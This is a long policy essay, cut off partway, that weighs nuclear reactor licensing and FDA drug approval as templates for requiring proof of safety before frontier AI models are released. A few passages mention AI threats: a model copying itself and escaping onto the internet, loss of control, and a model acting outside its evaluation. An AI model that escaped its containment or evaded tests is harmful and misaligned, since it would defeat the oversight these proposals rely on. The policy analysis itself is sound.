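# Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Drug Approval as Models for AI Rules That Require Proof of Safety

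## What proof-of-safety rules are, and why reactors and drugs are cited

A proof-of-safety rule forbids an activity until the applicant has shown a regulator that it is safe enough. The United States has such rules for nuclear reactors and new medicines. Since 2023, scientists, senators and some AI executives have proposed one for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the administration was studying a possible executive order for future models that might create security holes. He wanted them released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines can be sold in the United States.

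Hassett was thinking of Mythos, a model that the AI developer Anthropic had previewed a month earlier. Mythos could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic had limited its release to a handful of partner companies. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) described the plan as a vetting system to guard against cyber risks to business and government networks, which is much narrower than the comparison with drugs suggests.

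Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, asked for something broader on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* in October 2026. He wants AI companies to have to convince a regulator before release, as drug makers must convince the FDA, which he said costs around a billion dollars. The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) reported his remarks in *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that he had just attended a closed briefing for US senators where the idea came up. He left slightly more hopeful, but noted that senators who attend such briefings already worry about AI more than most of Congress does. He does not expect AI development to stop, but he wants developers to carry the burden of proof. He guesses that a year or two remain before matters get much worse.

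Shibu (2026), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, asked what approval would require. The comparison with drugs does not settle that question.

### The power to say no

Most rules about dangerous products let the seller decide whether to sell. Under liability law, the maker pays after the harm. At a 2023 hearing on AI, Senator Lindsey Graham gave the example of a ladder, whose buyer can sue if it fails. The threat of a lawsuit probably makes ladder makers more careful, but they don't need permission to sell one. Liability also does little about harm that is too large for the maker to pay for or that nobody can trace to its source.

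A duty to disclose only gives the government information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government. A developer with alarming results could still release the model as long as it had reported them.

A government can also test models without having the power to block their release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, runs evaluations, or structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. By May 2026 it had completed 40, some of them on unreleased models, under voluntary agreements with developers, Federal News Network reported. A law could make those tests compulsory and still let developers decide whether to release their models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind,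 proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organization that polices Wall Street under government oversight. Under his plan, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

Hassett and Hinton invoked a stronger kind of rule. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell call it approval regulation in *An FDA for AI* (2024). Under their definition, the regulator requires a firm to test before it takes some further step, such as selling a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step.

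Each part strengthens the other. The firm needs a favourable decision, so the regulator can dictate how the firm runs its tests and check that it complied. The firm also tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is likely to be higher than its own. Most of the cost therefore lies in the experiments rather than the final decision. Carpenter and Ezell add another incentive: a drug company earns more from its newest products than from its old ones, so it will return to the same regulator with new drugs and has reason to protect its reputation there. They draw these points partly from mathematical models of regulation, which simplify a lot, and they take no position on whether approval regulation is the best policy even for drugs.

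Approval regulation is one form of proof-of-safety rule. Reactor licensing is another, but it fits the definition of approval regulation less neatly. The applicant tests parts and materials, then argues, largely by calculation, how the whole plant would behave, because nobody melts a power reactor's core as a test. Speakers who cite reactors and drugs together tend to overlook this difference, which matters a great deal for AI.

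### Where the two regimes came from

In the United States, a company that wants to build or run a power reactor applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a safety analysis that describes the site, the design and the plant's calculated behaviour in accidents. The NRC's staff and an advisory committee of outside experts review the analysis, and members of the public with a stake in the outcome can contest the application at a hearing. The commission then grants the licence only if it finds reasonable assurance of adequate protection for the public.

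The system dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Congress had made reactors a government monopoly in 1946, but the 1954 law let private companies own them under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, which also had to promote nuclear power. Congress later judged that these two jobs conflicted, and in 1974 it split the agency and gave licensing to the new NRC.

Congress passed the 1954 law before the country had any commercial nuclear plants, so no disaster at a civilian plant prompted it. The law demanded proof of safety from an industry that did not yet exist. Advocates of AI licensing ask for roughly the same thing when they talk about models more dangerous than today's. The precedent is imperfect because by 1954 engineers had more than a decade of experience with military and research reactors and understood the chain reaction well.

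*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of AI, recounts the deadlier history of drug approval. In the summer of 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. The company checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance in its laboratory and shipped 633 crates, largely for children. A month later doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths. An American Medical Association laboratory then ran the first toxicity test on the liquid and found diethylene glycol, a deadly compound used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people died.

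Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA's veto was weak, because a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object within 60 days. Firms also did not have to show that a drug worked. Congress amended the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Most of these were outside the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug. The amendments required clinical trials that showed effectiveness as well as safety, gave the FDA 180 days to decide, and barred firms from selling a new drug without its approval.

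Under the modern system, the firm that applies for approval is called the sponsor, and it need not be the firm that discovered the drug. The sponsor tests the drug on animals, then registers it with the FDA as an investigational drug before giving it to people. Early trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and later ones measure safety and benefit in patients. The FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the sponsor does, though in less detail. Finally, the sponsor compiles and submits a very large file of trial and manufacturing data, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. After approval, the agency can order further studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

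Carpenter and Ezell stress that the FDA did not invent this sequence alone. Its standards developed alongside pharmacology and the science of experiments, and cancer researchers contributed heavily to the idea of testing in phases. If Congress created an AI agency today, it would have no comparable science to rely on.

### How the comparison reached AI

Both analogies came up on 16 May 2023, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, the scientist Gary Marcus and IBM's Christina Montgomery. Tech Policy Press published the transcript as *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*. Senator Graham made the nuclear comparison, saying that people cannot simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a commission governs how they build it and issues the licence. He asked Altman whether AI tools should need a licence too, and Altman replied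 that OpenAI had been calling for this.

Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors would check compliance. He intended this for models that might come on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work), not for the models of 2023.

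Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any system reached about 100 million people. The developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and explain why the benefits outweighed the harms, and outside scientists would review the case. Montgomery disagreed with both men about a new agency. IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier ones, though when Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast.

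A month later, Marcus (2023) gave more detail in *Replies to Senate Queries*. He proposed something similar to clinical trials for large deployments, little more than registration for small research deployments, and examiners who could demand more data or further safeguards. He had described the sequence to TechCrunch as a trial, a discussion of costs and benefits, another trial, and release at scale only if confidence held up. In the same written answers, he called current AI systems opaque and wrote that "we don't really know how they function". This is a reason for regulation, as Marcus argued, but it is also the main difficulty with his proposal, because an examiner who cannot predict how a system will behave has trouble knowing which further data to ask for.

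In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a more careful proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. The definition covers models that only might have such capabilities because a regulator would have to act before anyone knew whether a given model had them. They compared licensing for AI with the permissions that governments require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. They argued for licensing because it works before a breach, whereas a supervisory authority that issues fines acts afterward.

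Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring a licence to deploy a model, which they likened to drug approval, and also a licence to develop one. The case for licensing development is that a model can cause harm before release, because thieves can steal it and developers often use new models internally first. But they thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI and might be excessive for the models that existed then, and they warned that the field lacked a robust, comprehensive set of evaluations. They also cite a US poll from January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared, in which 52 percent supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs.

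By 2024 the comparison had led to specific proposals and objections. *Certified Safe* used aircraft certification as its main model and placed the first checkpoint before training. Carpenter and Ezell complained that the debate had so far relied on "vague metaphors", which seems a fair description of most of what the senators heard.

Proposals to pause AI development often include a proof-of-safety rule. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month halt so that governments could catch up, which is not quite such a rule because the halt would end whether or not anyone had learned anything. More than 1,100 technologists and researchers had backed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) described it. When Hinton left Google that May, he set a condition instead of a deadline. He told The New York Times, in a remark that Marcus quoted, that developers should not scale AI up further "until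 they have understood whether they can control it".

Later proposals followed Hinton's pattern. A public statement in October 2025, which Hinton signed, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an international agreement to halt dangerous AI advances until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk.

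These proposals require approval for the research itself rather than for the release of a product. They also make a vague standard more damaging. The FDA approves new drugs every year, so firms know that its standard can be met. If nobody can say what evidence would end a pause, a conditional halt is in practice permanent. Some supporters might accept that outcome, but it would be a ban rather than a licensing system.

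### Failure physics

Whether such a bar can exist for AI depends on what people know about how AI goes wrong, and it helps to distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is anything that could do harm, while risk includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. For example, reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, which is a hazard at every plant. The risk depends on how often the cooling pumps and their backups fail and how much radioactive material escapes when they do.

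Engineers can estimate those quantities because they have watched pumps wear out and measured how metal behaves when it overheats. Failure physics is a convenient name for this tested knowledge of how a system's parts fail, which is good enough to calculate how often they fail and what happens when they do.

Drug regulators can predict much less from theory than reactor regulators can. Nobody can reliably work out from a molecule's structure how many patients in ten thousand will suffer liver damage. But according to Carpenter and Ezell, drug regulators have a fairly settled idea of where to look for harm and a way to count it. Liver damage is a defined event with known consequences, doctors can detect it, and trials enrol enough patients for ordinary statistics to apply. A subfield of medicine studies the harm that cancer drugs do to the heart. Since drug approval relies mostly on counting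 harms, while reactor licensing relies mostly on calculation, the lack of anything like reactor engineering for AI does not by itself mean that AI licensing must fail.

Counting may not work either. Carpenter and Ezell draw on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them. They argue that the uncertainty about AI may be worse, because some of the harms that matter may be ones nobody has yet imagined, and nobody can count an event in a trial without first defining it. They do not treat this as proof that approval regulation is impossible for AI, because the conditions might be met later. In September 2026, Hinton called loss of control over AI a significant danger, but said that experts' estimates of its probability are guesses, according to Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow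 artificial intelligence*.

Still, a licensing regime does more than estimate risk. It makes applicants identify themselves and their products, register tests before running them, let inspectors in and report faults afterwards. A regulator can enforce most of these requirements without a theory of how the product fails. Deciding whether to approve the product is harder, because that requires a standard that obtainable evidence could meet. For AI, the questions are which parts of reactor licensing and drug approval work without a theory of how the system fails, and whether those parts are enough to justify giving a regulator a veto.

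## The legal tests: adequate protection for reactors, substantial evidence for drugs

Hassett's phrase "proven safe" overstates what either regulator demands. A reactor owner must give the NRC reasonable assurance that the public will have adequate protection. A drug company must show the FDA that its product is safe for the uses on its label and supply substantial evidence that it works. Congress left several of these terms undefined, so much of their meaning comes from regulations and lawsuits.

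### How safe a reactor must be

The main reactor standard is section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act, codified as *License applications*. An applicant must supply whatever information the NRC needs to find that the plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The NRC's regulations set out the findings in more detail. Under 10 CFR 50.57, *Issuance of operating license*, the agency needs "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run "without endangering the health and safety of the public". It must also find that the owner built the plant as described and is competent to run it. 10 CFR Part 53, a newer set of rules meant mainly for advanced reactors, repeats the reasonable-assurance wording.

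The NRC must have reasonable assurance that a plant provides adequate protection, meaning that it keeps the risk to the public within an acceptable limit, but neither that limit nor the confidence required is defined as a number.

The Supreme Court took up the first contested reactor licence in 1961. Five years earlier, the Power Reactor Development Company had applied to build an experimental breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee was at best noncommittal about the reactor's safety, according to the Court's decision in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The commission issued a provisional construction permit anyway. It admitted nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release, but it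 expected research to settle this before start-up. Three labour unions argued that the commission had to make its full safety finding before construction began.

The court sided with the commission. To permit construction, the commission needed only enough information for reasonable assurance about the safety of a reactor of that general type at that site. It could wait to make a definitive finding about the finished design until the company asked to operate the plant. Justice Brennan reasoned that reactors were changing quickly and that engineers might solve hard problems while building one. The company bore the financial risk, since both it and the government conceded that the commission could give no weight to money already spent. Even with an operating licence, the plant would have to reach full power in steps, with a public hearing at each.

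Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, didn't believe that regulators could ignore what a company had already spent. Once millions had been invested, he wrote, momentum would be on the company's side, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" The plant got permission to run, and in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though without a dangerous release of radiation. We can't tell from one accident whether sunk costs swayed the commission, but Douglas's worry applies to any regime that approves a project in stages.

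An AI regulator could likewise allow a developer to train a model after seeing only partial evidence of safety, and postpone the real decision until release. With a reactor, that delay poses little danger to the public, because a half-built plant has no fuel and cannot melt down. But as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, a trained model already has whatever dangerous abilities it is going to have, and thieves or the developer's staff can use it before any release decision. The training permit would therefore need much stronger evidence than the Detroit permit did, even though the model would not yet exist for anyone to test.

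### Whether safety has a price

The next big question was whether the NRC could consider cost when deciding whether to order "backfits", which are changes to plants it has already licensed. By the early 1980s critics complained that the agency let old plants go without improvements and that its staff had imposed billions of dollars of needless work. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that it would order a backfit only if the change substantially increased safety and the gain justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the agency could never consider cost.

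The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both positions in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). Judge Mikva read the Atomic Energy Act as having two tiers. Under the first, the NRC decides what adequate protection requires and imposes it on every plant, whatever the expense. Under the second, it may order further improvements and weigh their costs against their benefits as strictly as it likes. The court threw out the 1985 rule because it left the NRC room to consider cost when redefining adequate protection. The revised 1988 rule no longer allowed this, as NRC guidelines explain, and the court upheld it in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

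The D.C. Circuit stressed in its 1987 opinion that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. But the NRC cannot accept more risk because a plant is more useful. The court quoted a 1973 licensing decision about the Maine Yankee plant, which held that a reactor is "no safer because it is needed". A separate environmental statute does require the agency to weigh a plant's benefits against its risks before licensing it, according to ELR's summary of *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC*. A region's need for power can therefore help justify building a plant that meets the safety standard.

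Judge Williams agreed with the result in 1987 but thought his colleagues had gone too far. The NRC itself accepted that cost was irrelevant to adequate protection, so the court did not need to rule on it. He could also imagine an energy shortage so severe that it killed more people than a very expensive safety measure would save, and wrote that a law that ignored cost would then be a "suicide pact". He considered this unlikely for nuclear power, which had substitutes. Such a case is easier to imagine for AI, where a regulator might hold back a model that could have sped up the search for treatments.

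Cost may also influence the lower tier more than it appears to. The NRC decides what "adequate" means, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether an engineer who called a level of protection adequate had considered the cost of the next level.

### Whether assurance means 95 percent

In 2009 the NRC had to say how sure it must be that a reactor is safe before renewing its license. AmerGen, which owned Oyster Creek in New Jersey, then the country's oldest operating commercial reactor, had applied to run it for another 20 years. In the 1980s wet sand had corroded the steel shell around the reactor. By the end of 1992 workers had removed the sand and coated the steel with epoxy. AmerGen promised to measure the steel's thickness by ultrasound every four years, but a coalition of local and environmental groups argued that this was too infrequent.

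The licensing board, a panel of three judges who hear such disputes for the NRC, found that the shell had at least 0.064 inch of steel to spare. If corrosion resumed, it would remove at most about 0.0035 inch a year, or 0.014 inch between two measurements, so the owner would notice the problem while most of that margin remained.

The groups replied that reasonable assurance should mean 95% confidence that the shell would stay thick enough. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of AmerGen Energy Company, LLC* (2009), the commissioners refused to adopt that figure or any other. They held that reasonable assurance rests on compliance with the regulations and on "sound technical judgment of the particulars of a case". AmerGen had to show compliance by a preponderance of the evidence, which in ordinary legal usage means that compliance is more likely than not.

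The "more likely than not" standard is less lax than it sounds, because the board was applying it to a requirement that already contained a large margin. Oyster Creek's licence called for a safety factor of 2, so the stress on the shell in the specified accident could be no more than half of what would make it fail. AmerGen had to show that the shell would probably stay twice as strong as the accident required, which is much more reassuring than showing that it would probably hold. Most of the caution in reactor licensing is in engineering criteria of this kind, and the legal standard of proof applies only to whether a plant meets them.

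Using the phrase "reasonable assurance" in AI rules would not supply the criteria that regulators use to apply it to reactors. No one has a safety factor for a language model. An AI regulator would have to judge directly whether a model will cause a catastrophe, and "probably not" would be an unacceptable answer. Even the 95% confidence that the New Jersey groups wanted would be far too low. If a regulator were rightly 95% confident that each of 20 models would not cause a catastrophe, it should expect one of them to cause one.

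The courts gave the NRC wide discretion. The Third Circuit's *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011) upheld the renewal two months after the Fukushima disaster. The judges had asked the parties whether Fukushima changed anything and concluded that it did not. They would not second-guess technical decisions within the agency's expertise. Such deference makes sense when the agency has that expertise, but a new AI agency might receive it before earning it. Alternatively, courts might expect clearer reasons from an agency with no track record.

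### What a drug company must show

Congress wrote a more detailed test for drugs. Section 355(d) of title 21 of the U.S. Code lists the grounds on which the FDA must refuse an application, and three of them concern safety. The FDA must refuse if the company has not run adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe. It must also refuse if the tests show that the drug is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe. The third ground is that the FDA has too little information to decide whether the drug is safe.

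The phrase "substantial evidence" belongs to the statute's separate clause on effectiveness. The statute defines it as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including studies in people, by qualified experts. The results must be good enough that such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label promises. Experts don't have to be unanimous, but a doctor's impression that patients got better is not enough. Using "substantial evidence" as a safety standard for AI confuses the test for a drug's effectiveness with the test for its safety. Congress was less specific about evidence of safety, for which it required whatever methods science reasonably offers.

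The drug Lutrexin shows that a drug can meet the safety requirement without meeting the effectiveness requirement. When its maker, Hynson, applied under the 1938 law, the FDA told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims of effectiveness, but let the application take effect because the law then considered only safety. After the 1962 amendments, Hynson submitted evidence of effectiveness, and an outside scientific panel found it insufficient, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973). The FDA then moved to withdraw its approval, although nobody had discovered a new danger in the drug.

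In practice the FDA weighs a drug's safety against its benefit, although that balance does not appear in the grounds for refusing approval. Many cancer drugs poison healthy tissue, damage that no regulator would accept from a headache pill. The agency treats a drug as safe when its expected benefit justifies its risk, a practice the Supreme Court described in 1979 in a case about laetrile, an unproven cancer remedy. In 2012 Congress told the FDA to use a structured framework for weighing benefits and risks, but under the text now in the U.S. Code, the framework does not change the criteria for approval.

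The sharpest legal difference from reactors is that the FDA can weigh a drug's dangers against a patient's need for it. It routinely accepts dangerous drugs for dying patients, while the NRC cannot accept a weaker containment shell because a city needs electricity.

The required amount of evidence has also changed. Congress wrote "investigations" in the plural in 1962, and the FDA generally took this to mean at least two convincing trials. In 1997 Congress let the agency accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence", if the relevant science supports it. That evidence can include results from closely related drugs or laboratory work on how the drug acts.

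The FDA has since moved towards making this exception the norm. In September 2025 it announced a process for some very rare genetic diseases under which one trial with strong confirmatory evidence could suffice. In February 2026 Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, another senior official, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency's default for new drugs would become one pivotal trial (a controlled trial on which approval mainly rests) plus confirmatory evidence. They argued that drug research had become precise enough to make a routine second trial unnecessary.

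The argument for relying on a single drug trial, whether or not it is right, depends on biological knowledge from outside the trial. If scientists understand how a drug acts, one good result is less likely to be a fluke. An AI developer with one impressive evaluation usually has much less outside knowledge to support the result.

Accelerated approval relaxes the test in another way. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious illnesses based on a substitute measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to confirm the benefit in later trials, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if those trials fail to do so. Patients get promising treatments sooner, but sometimes the drugs turn out not to help. An AI version would need a test score that reliably predicted harm in use, and a way to recall the model if the prediction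 failed.

### Who has to persuade, and what happens when time runs out

Both regimes put the burden of proof on the applicant, but they differ in who can object. A member of the public who contests a reactor licence at a hearing must first produce enough evidence to raise a real doubt, which the applicant must then answer. At Oyster Creek the objectors had one expert witness against AmerGen's 15 and the NRC staff's five, and the board dismissed several of his points as speculation. The drug statute gives the applicant a hearing and a court appeal against a refusal or withdrawal of approval, but it has no matching procedure for patients who think an approval was a mistake.

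An AI law with hearings like those in nuclear licensing would need to let challengers examine the model. Otherwise they would face the developer's experts with little more than access to the public product and suspicions about what they could not see.

What happens when the FDA misses a deadline matters at least as much. Under the 60-day rule of 1938, a drug was approved if an overworked examiner did not act in time. Since 1962, a late decision has kept the drug off the market. The regulations still set a 60-day limit, but only for deciding whether an application is complete enough to review, according to the eCFR's *Filing an NDA and receiving an ANDA*. The agency and the company can agree to extend the review itself.

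Clinical trials are still approved by default. Under the U.S. Code, a company can start a trial 30 days after it sends the FDA the required information, unless the agency stops it with a "clinical hold". The agency can also impose a hold later if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the trial's subjects. Default approval makes sense here because a trial exposes a limited number of people to the drug, under supervision, while selling it can expose millions.

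Reactors have no such shortcut, because the NRC must make a positive safety finding before a plant runs, and its failure to act never grants a licence. The U.S. Code allows temporary operating licences that let a plant start before a required hearing has ended, but the NRC must still find reasonable assurance of adequate protection.

For AI, what happens when the agency doesn't act would probably decide more cases than the wording of the safety standard. If models could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected, Congress or a hostile president could gut the regime by cutting the agency's staff. If models needed express approval, the same cuts would delay every developer. The drug system lets supervised tests proceed by default but requires express approval for sale. That compromise looks attractive, but it works for AI only if tests are limited, and a model with internet access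 during an evaluation may act outside the test.

### A model without a label

A company must show that its drug is safe and effective under the conditions "prescribed, recommended, or suggested in the proposed labeling". This wording narrows the impossible question of whether a chemical is safe to whether a particular dose helps patients with a particular disease enough to justify its side effects, which a trial can address.

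A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a drug's approved uses. Its developer could write a narrow label, such as help with programming, and show that the model is safe for programmers who use it as directed. Other people would still use it to write malware or ask about their chest pains. Doctors also prescribe drugs for uses the FDA never approved, but they judge whether the drug suits the patient, and usually no one does that for a chatbot's users. If the developer instead listed everything people do with the model, it would need evidence for thousands of uses, many of which customers would invent only after release.

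Some of the refusal grounds would be easy for a developer to avoid. A developer that ran every good evaluation available could say that it had used all methods reasonably applicable, however weak those methods were. It would still have to get past the other two safety grounds. The statute could be read strictly or leniently on these: a strict regulator might have to refuse every frontier model for lack of information, while a lenient one would have to set a modest standard for "safe".

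Weighing benefits against risks is also harder for frontier models than for drugs, because harm to people who don't use the product is closer to the norm. A patient who takes a cancer drug mostly gets both the benefit and the side effects, and can refuse the treatment. Antibiotics are one exception, because their overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. A software company may save money with a frontier model while a hospital that never used the model loses its records to an attacker who did. If a regulator simply added up the gains and losses, small conveniences for a billion users could outweigh a grave risk to bystanders who had no say.

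Reactor law fits that pattern better. A plant's neighbours bear most of the danger from an accident, while its customers may live far away, and the law entitles the neighbours to adequate protection no matter how much the customers want the power. A similar test for AI would require the regulator to set a level of protection against each severe harm, regardless of the model's commercial or scientific value, and then find that the model met it. The regulator would not need a list of intended uses, but it would need a way to tell how much protection a given set of safeguards provides.

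A regulator could adapt the two-tier reading from 1987 to AI by setting a minimum standard of protection against catastrophic harm to outsiders, which no benefit could lower. Once a model met that standard, the regulator would weigh its benefits against ordinary harms, such as bad advice to users. This would answer the objection about bystanders better than the drug test does. It would still leave Judge Williams's problem for a model whose absence might itself lead to many deaths, and Congress would have to decide whether the minimum standard should hold even then.

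## How a reactor is shown to be safe before it runs

Engineers have two ways to assess how much protection a reactor's safeguards provide. In deterministic analysis, they assume a particular severe accident has happened and calculate whether the plant would contain it. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they estimate how often the safeguards would fail in combination and let the core melt. American licensing developed around deterministic analysis, and PRA followed in the 1970s, partly as a check on it. The NRC's newest rules give PRA a much bigger role.

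### Accidents chosen in advance

Deterministic analysis starts from a list of design-basis accidents, which a plant must withstand without serious harm to the public. The list for a conventional reactor includes the rupture of a main cooling pipe and the sudden ejection of a control rod, one of the rods that limit the chain reaction. The applicant must show that the plant can withstand these accidents, but doesn't have to show how likely they are.

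Most of the protection comes from layered barriers. Ceramic fuel pellets trap most of the radioactive material, and thin metal tubes called cladding seal in the pellets. A steel vessel and its pipes enclose the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. The equipment that protects these barriers must meet the single-failure criterion, which means it must still work if any one component fails at the worst moment. This is why a plant has two emergency diesel generators where one would be enough. The criterion does not require the equipment to withstand two failures at once.

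The best-developed example is the loss-of-coolant accident. The water in a typical American reactor is under such high pressure that if a large pipe broke, most of it would flash to steam and escape within about a minute. The chain reaction would stop, but the fuel would still give off several percent of the heat it produces at full power. Emergency pumps would have to flood the core again before the fuel's cladding failed.

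10 CFR 50.46, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, sets the NRC's limits for this accident. The cladding may not get hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Not far above that temperature, the zirconium in the cladding reacts with steam so fast that the reaction's own heat can raise the temperature further. Oxidation may not consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point, because oxidized metal is brittle and may shatter when cold water hits it. The rule also caps the hydrogen that the reaction releases, since hydrogen can explode. The core must keep a shape that water can flow through, and cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it.

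The applicant has to show all this with computer codes. It must calculate the effects of pipe breaks of many sizes and locations, up to the largest pipe breaking completely and water pouring out of both ends. It must also compare the code with experiments, estimate the code's uncertainty, and show "a high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits. NRC guidance treats 95 percent as high enough. The commissioners refused to make that figure part of the reasonable assurance standard at Oyster Creek, but here it applies to one calculated quantity in an accident that the plant will probably never have. An applicant can avoid the uncertainty calculation by using pessimistic assumptions that the NRC prescribes.

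The experiments mattered because the early codes could be wrong. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor, and escaping steam carried the emergency water out through the break before the water reached the core. The results set off long public hearings, and the limits followed in 1974. The Idaho engineers later built a small working reactor, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, and in 1978 began staging loss-of-coolant accidents in it. In the first test with the nuclear core at power, the cladding stayed cooler than predicted.

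A plant's calculated peak cladding temperature can be close to the limit. The owner of Palo Verde, a plant in Arizona, calculated a peak of 2,110 °F, according to the safety report quoted in Nuclear Power Blog (2010). That is 90 degrees below the limit, but the limit itself is more than a thousand degrees below the cladding's melting point. If a company finds an error that changes its calculated peak by more than 50 degrees, it must tell the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for correcting it.

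Even here, the rule has lagged behind the research. NRC research found new ways for cladding to become brittle, and the agency proposed replacement limits in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*. Its staff sent the commissioners a final version in March 2016 with a covering paper, McCree's *Draft Final Rule* (2016). Ten years later the old limits were still in force. Outsiders have petitioned for both stricter and looser limits. A 2009 petition, analysed in the NRC staff's *Technical Safety Analysis of PRM-50-93/95*, alleged that the 2,200-degree limit was not cautious enough. Another, described in the Federal Register, asked the agency to remove the temperature and oxidation limits and cap the share of fuel rods that may burst.

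Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues (2026) explain in *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution Toward Fuel Fragmentation* that the temperature and oxidation limits are proxies for whether water can still cool the core. Regulators separately required the core to keep a coolable shape, partly to guard against failures they had not foreseen. One such failure has since become a serious concern: fuel that has spent a long time in a reactor can crumble and spill out of a burst tube. The experiments on such fuel heated it by 5 °C a second, a rate that researchers took from older studies of brittleness and that does not match a real accident. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the data may not apply to every loss-of-coolant accident. After half a century of work on one well-understood accident, experts still argue about whether the tests resemble it. AI evaluators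 have the same problem and should probably not expect to settle it quickly.

### Putting numbers on a blackout

A plant can pass every deterministic test and still melt down if two things fail together that the designers assumed would not. Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to search for such combinations and estimate how often they will occur.

The analyst first draws an event tree. It starts with an initiating event, such as a lost connection to the electricity grid, and splits in two at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure. Every path through the tree ends with either a safe plant or a damaged core. To find how often a path will occur, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path.

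Those probabilities often come from fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its causes. A diesel generator fails to supply power if it has no fuel, its starting system doesn't work, the breaker that connects it stays open, or it is out of service for maintenance. Each cause has its own causes, which the analyst traces back to parts whose failure rates are known from experience.

Take a station blackout, in which a plant loses the grid and both its diesel generators. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose the plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. Each generator fails 2 percent of the time when needed, and there is a 10 percent chance that nobody restores power before the core overheats. If the generators fail independently, the frequency of core damage from this path is

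0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0000012 a year,

or 1.2 in a million.

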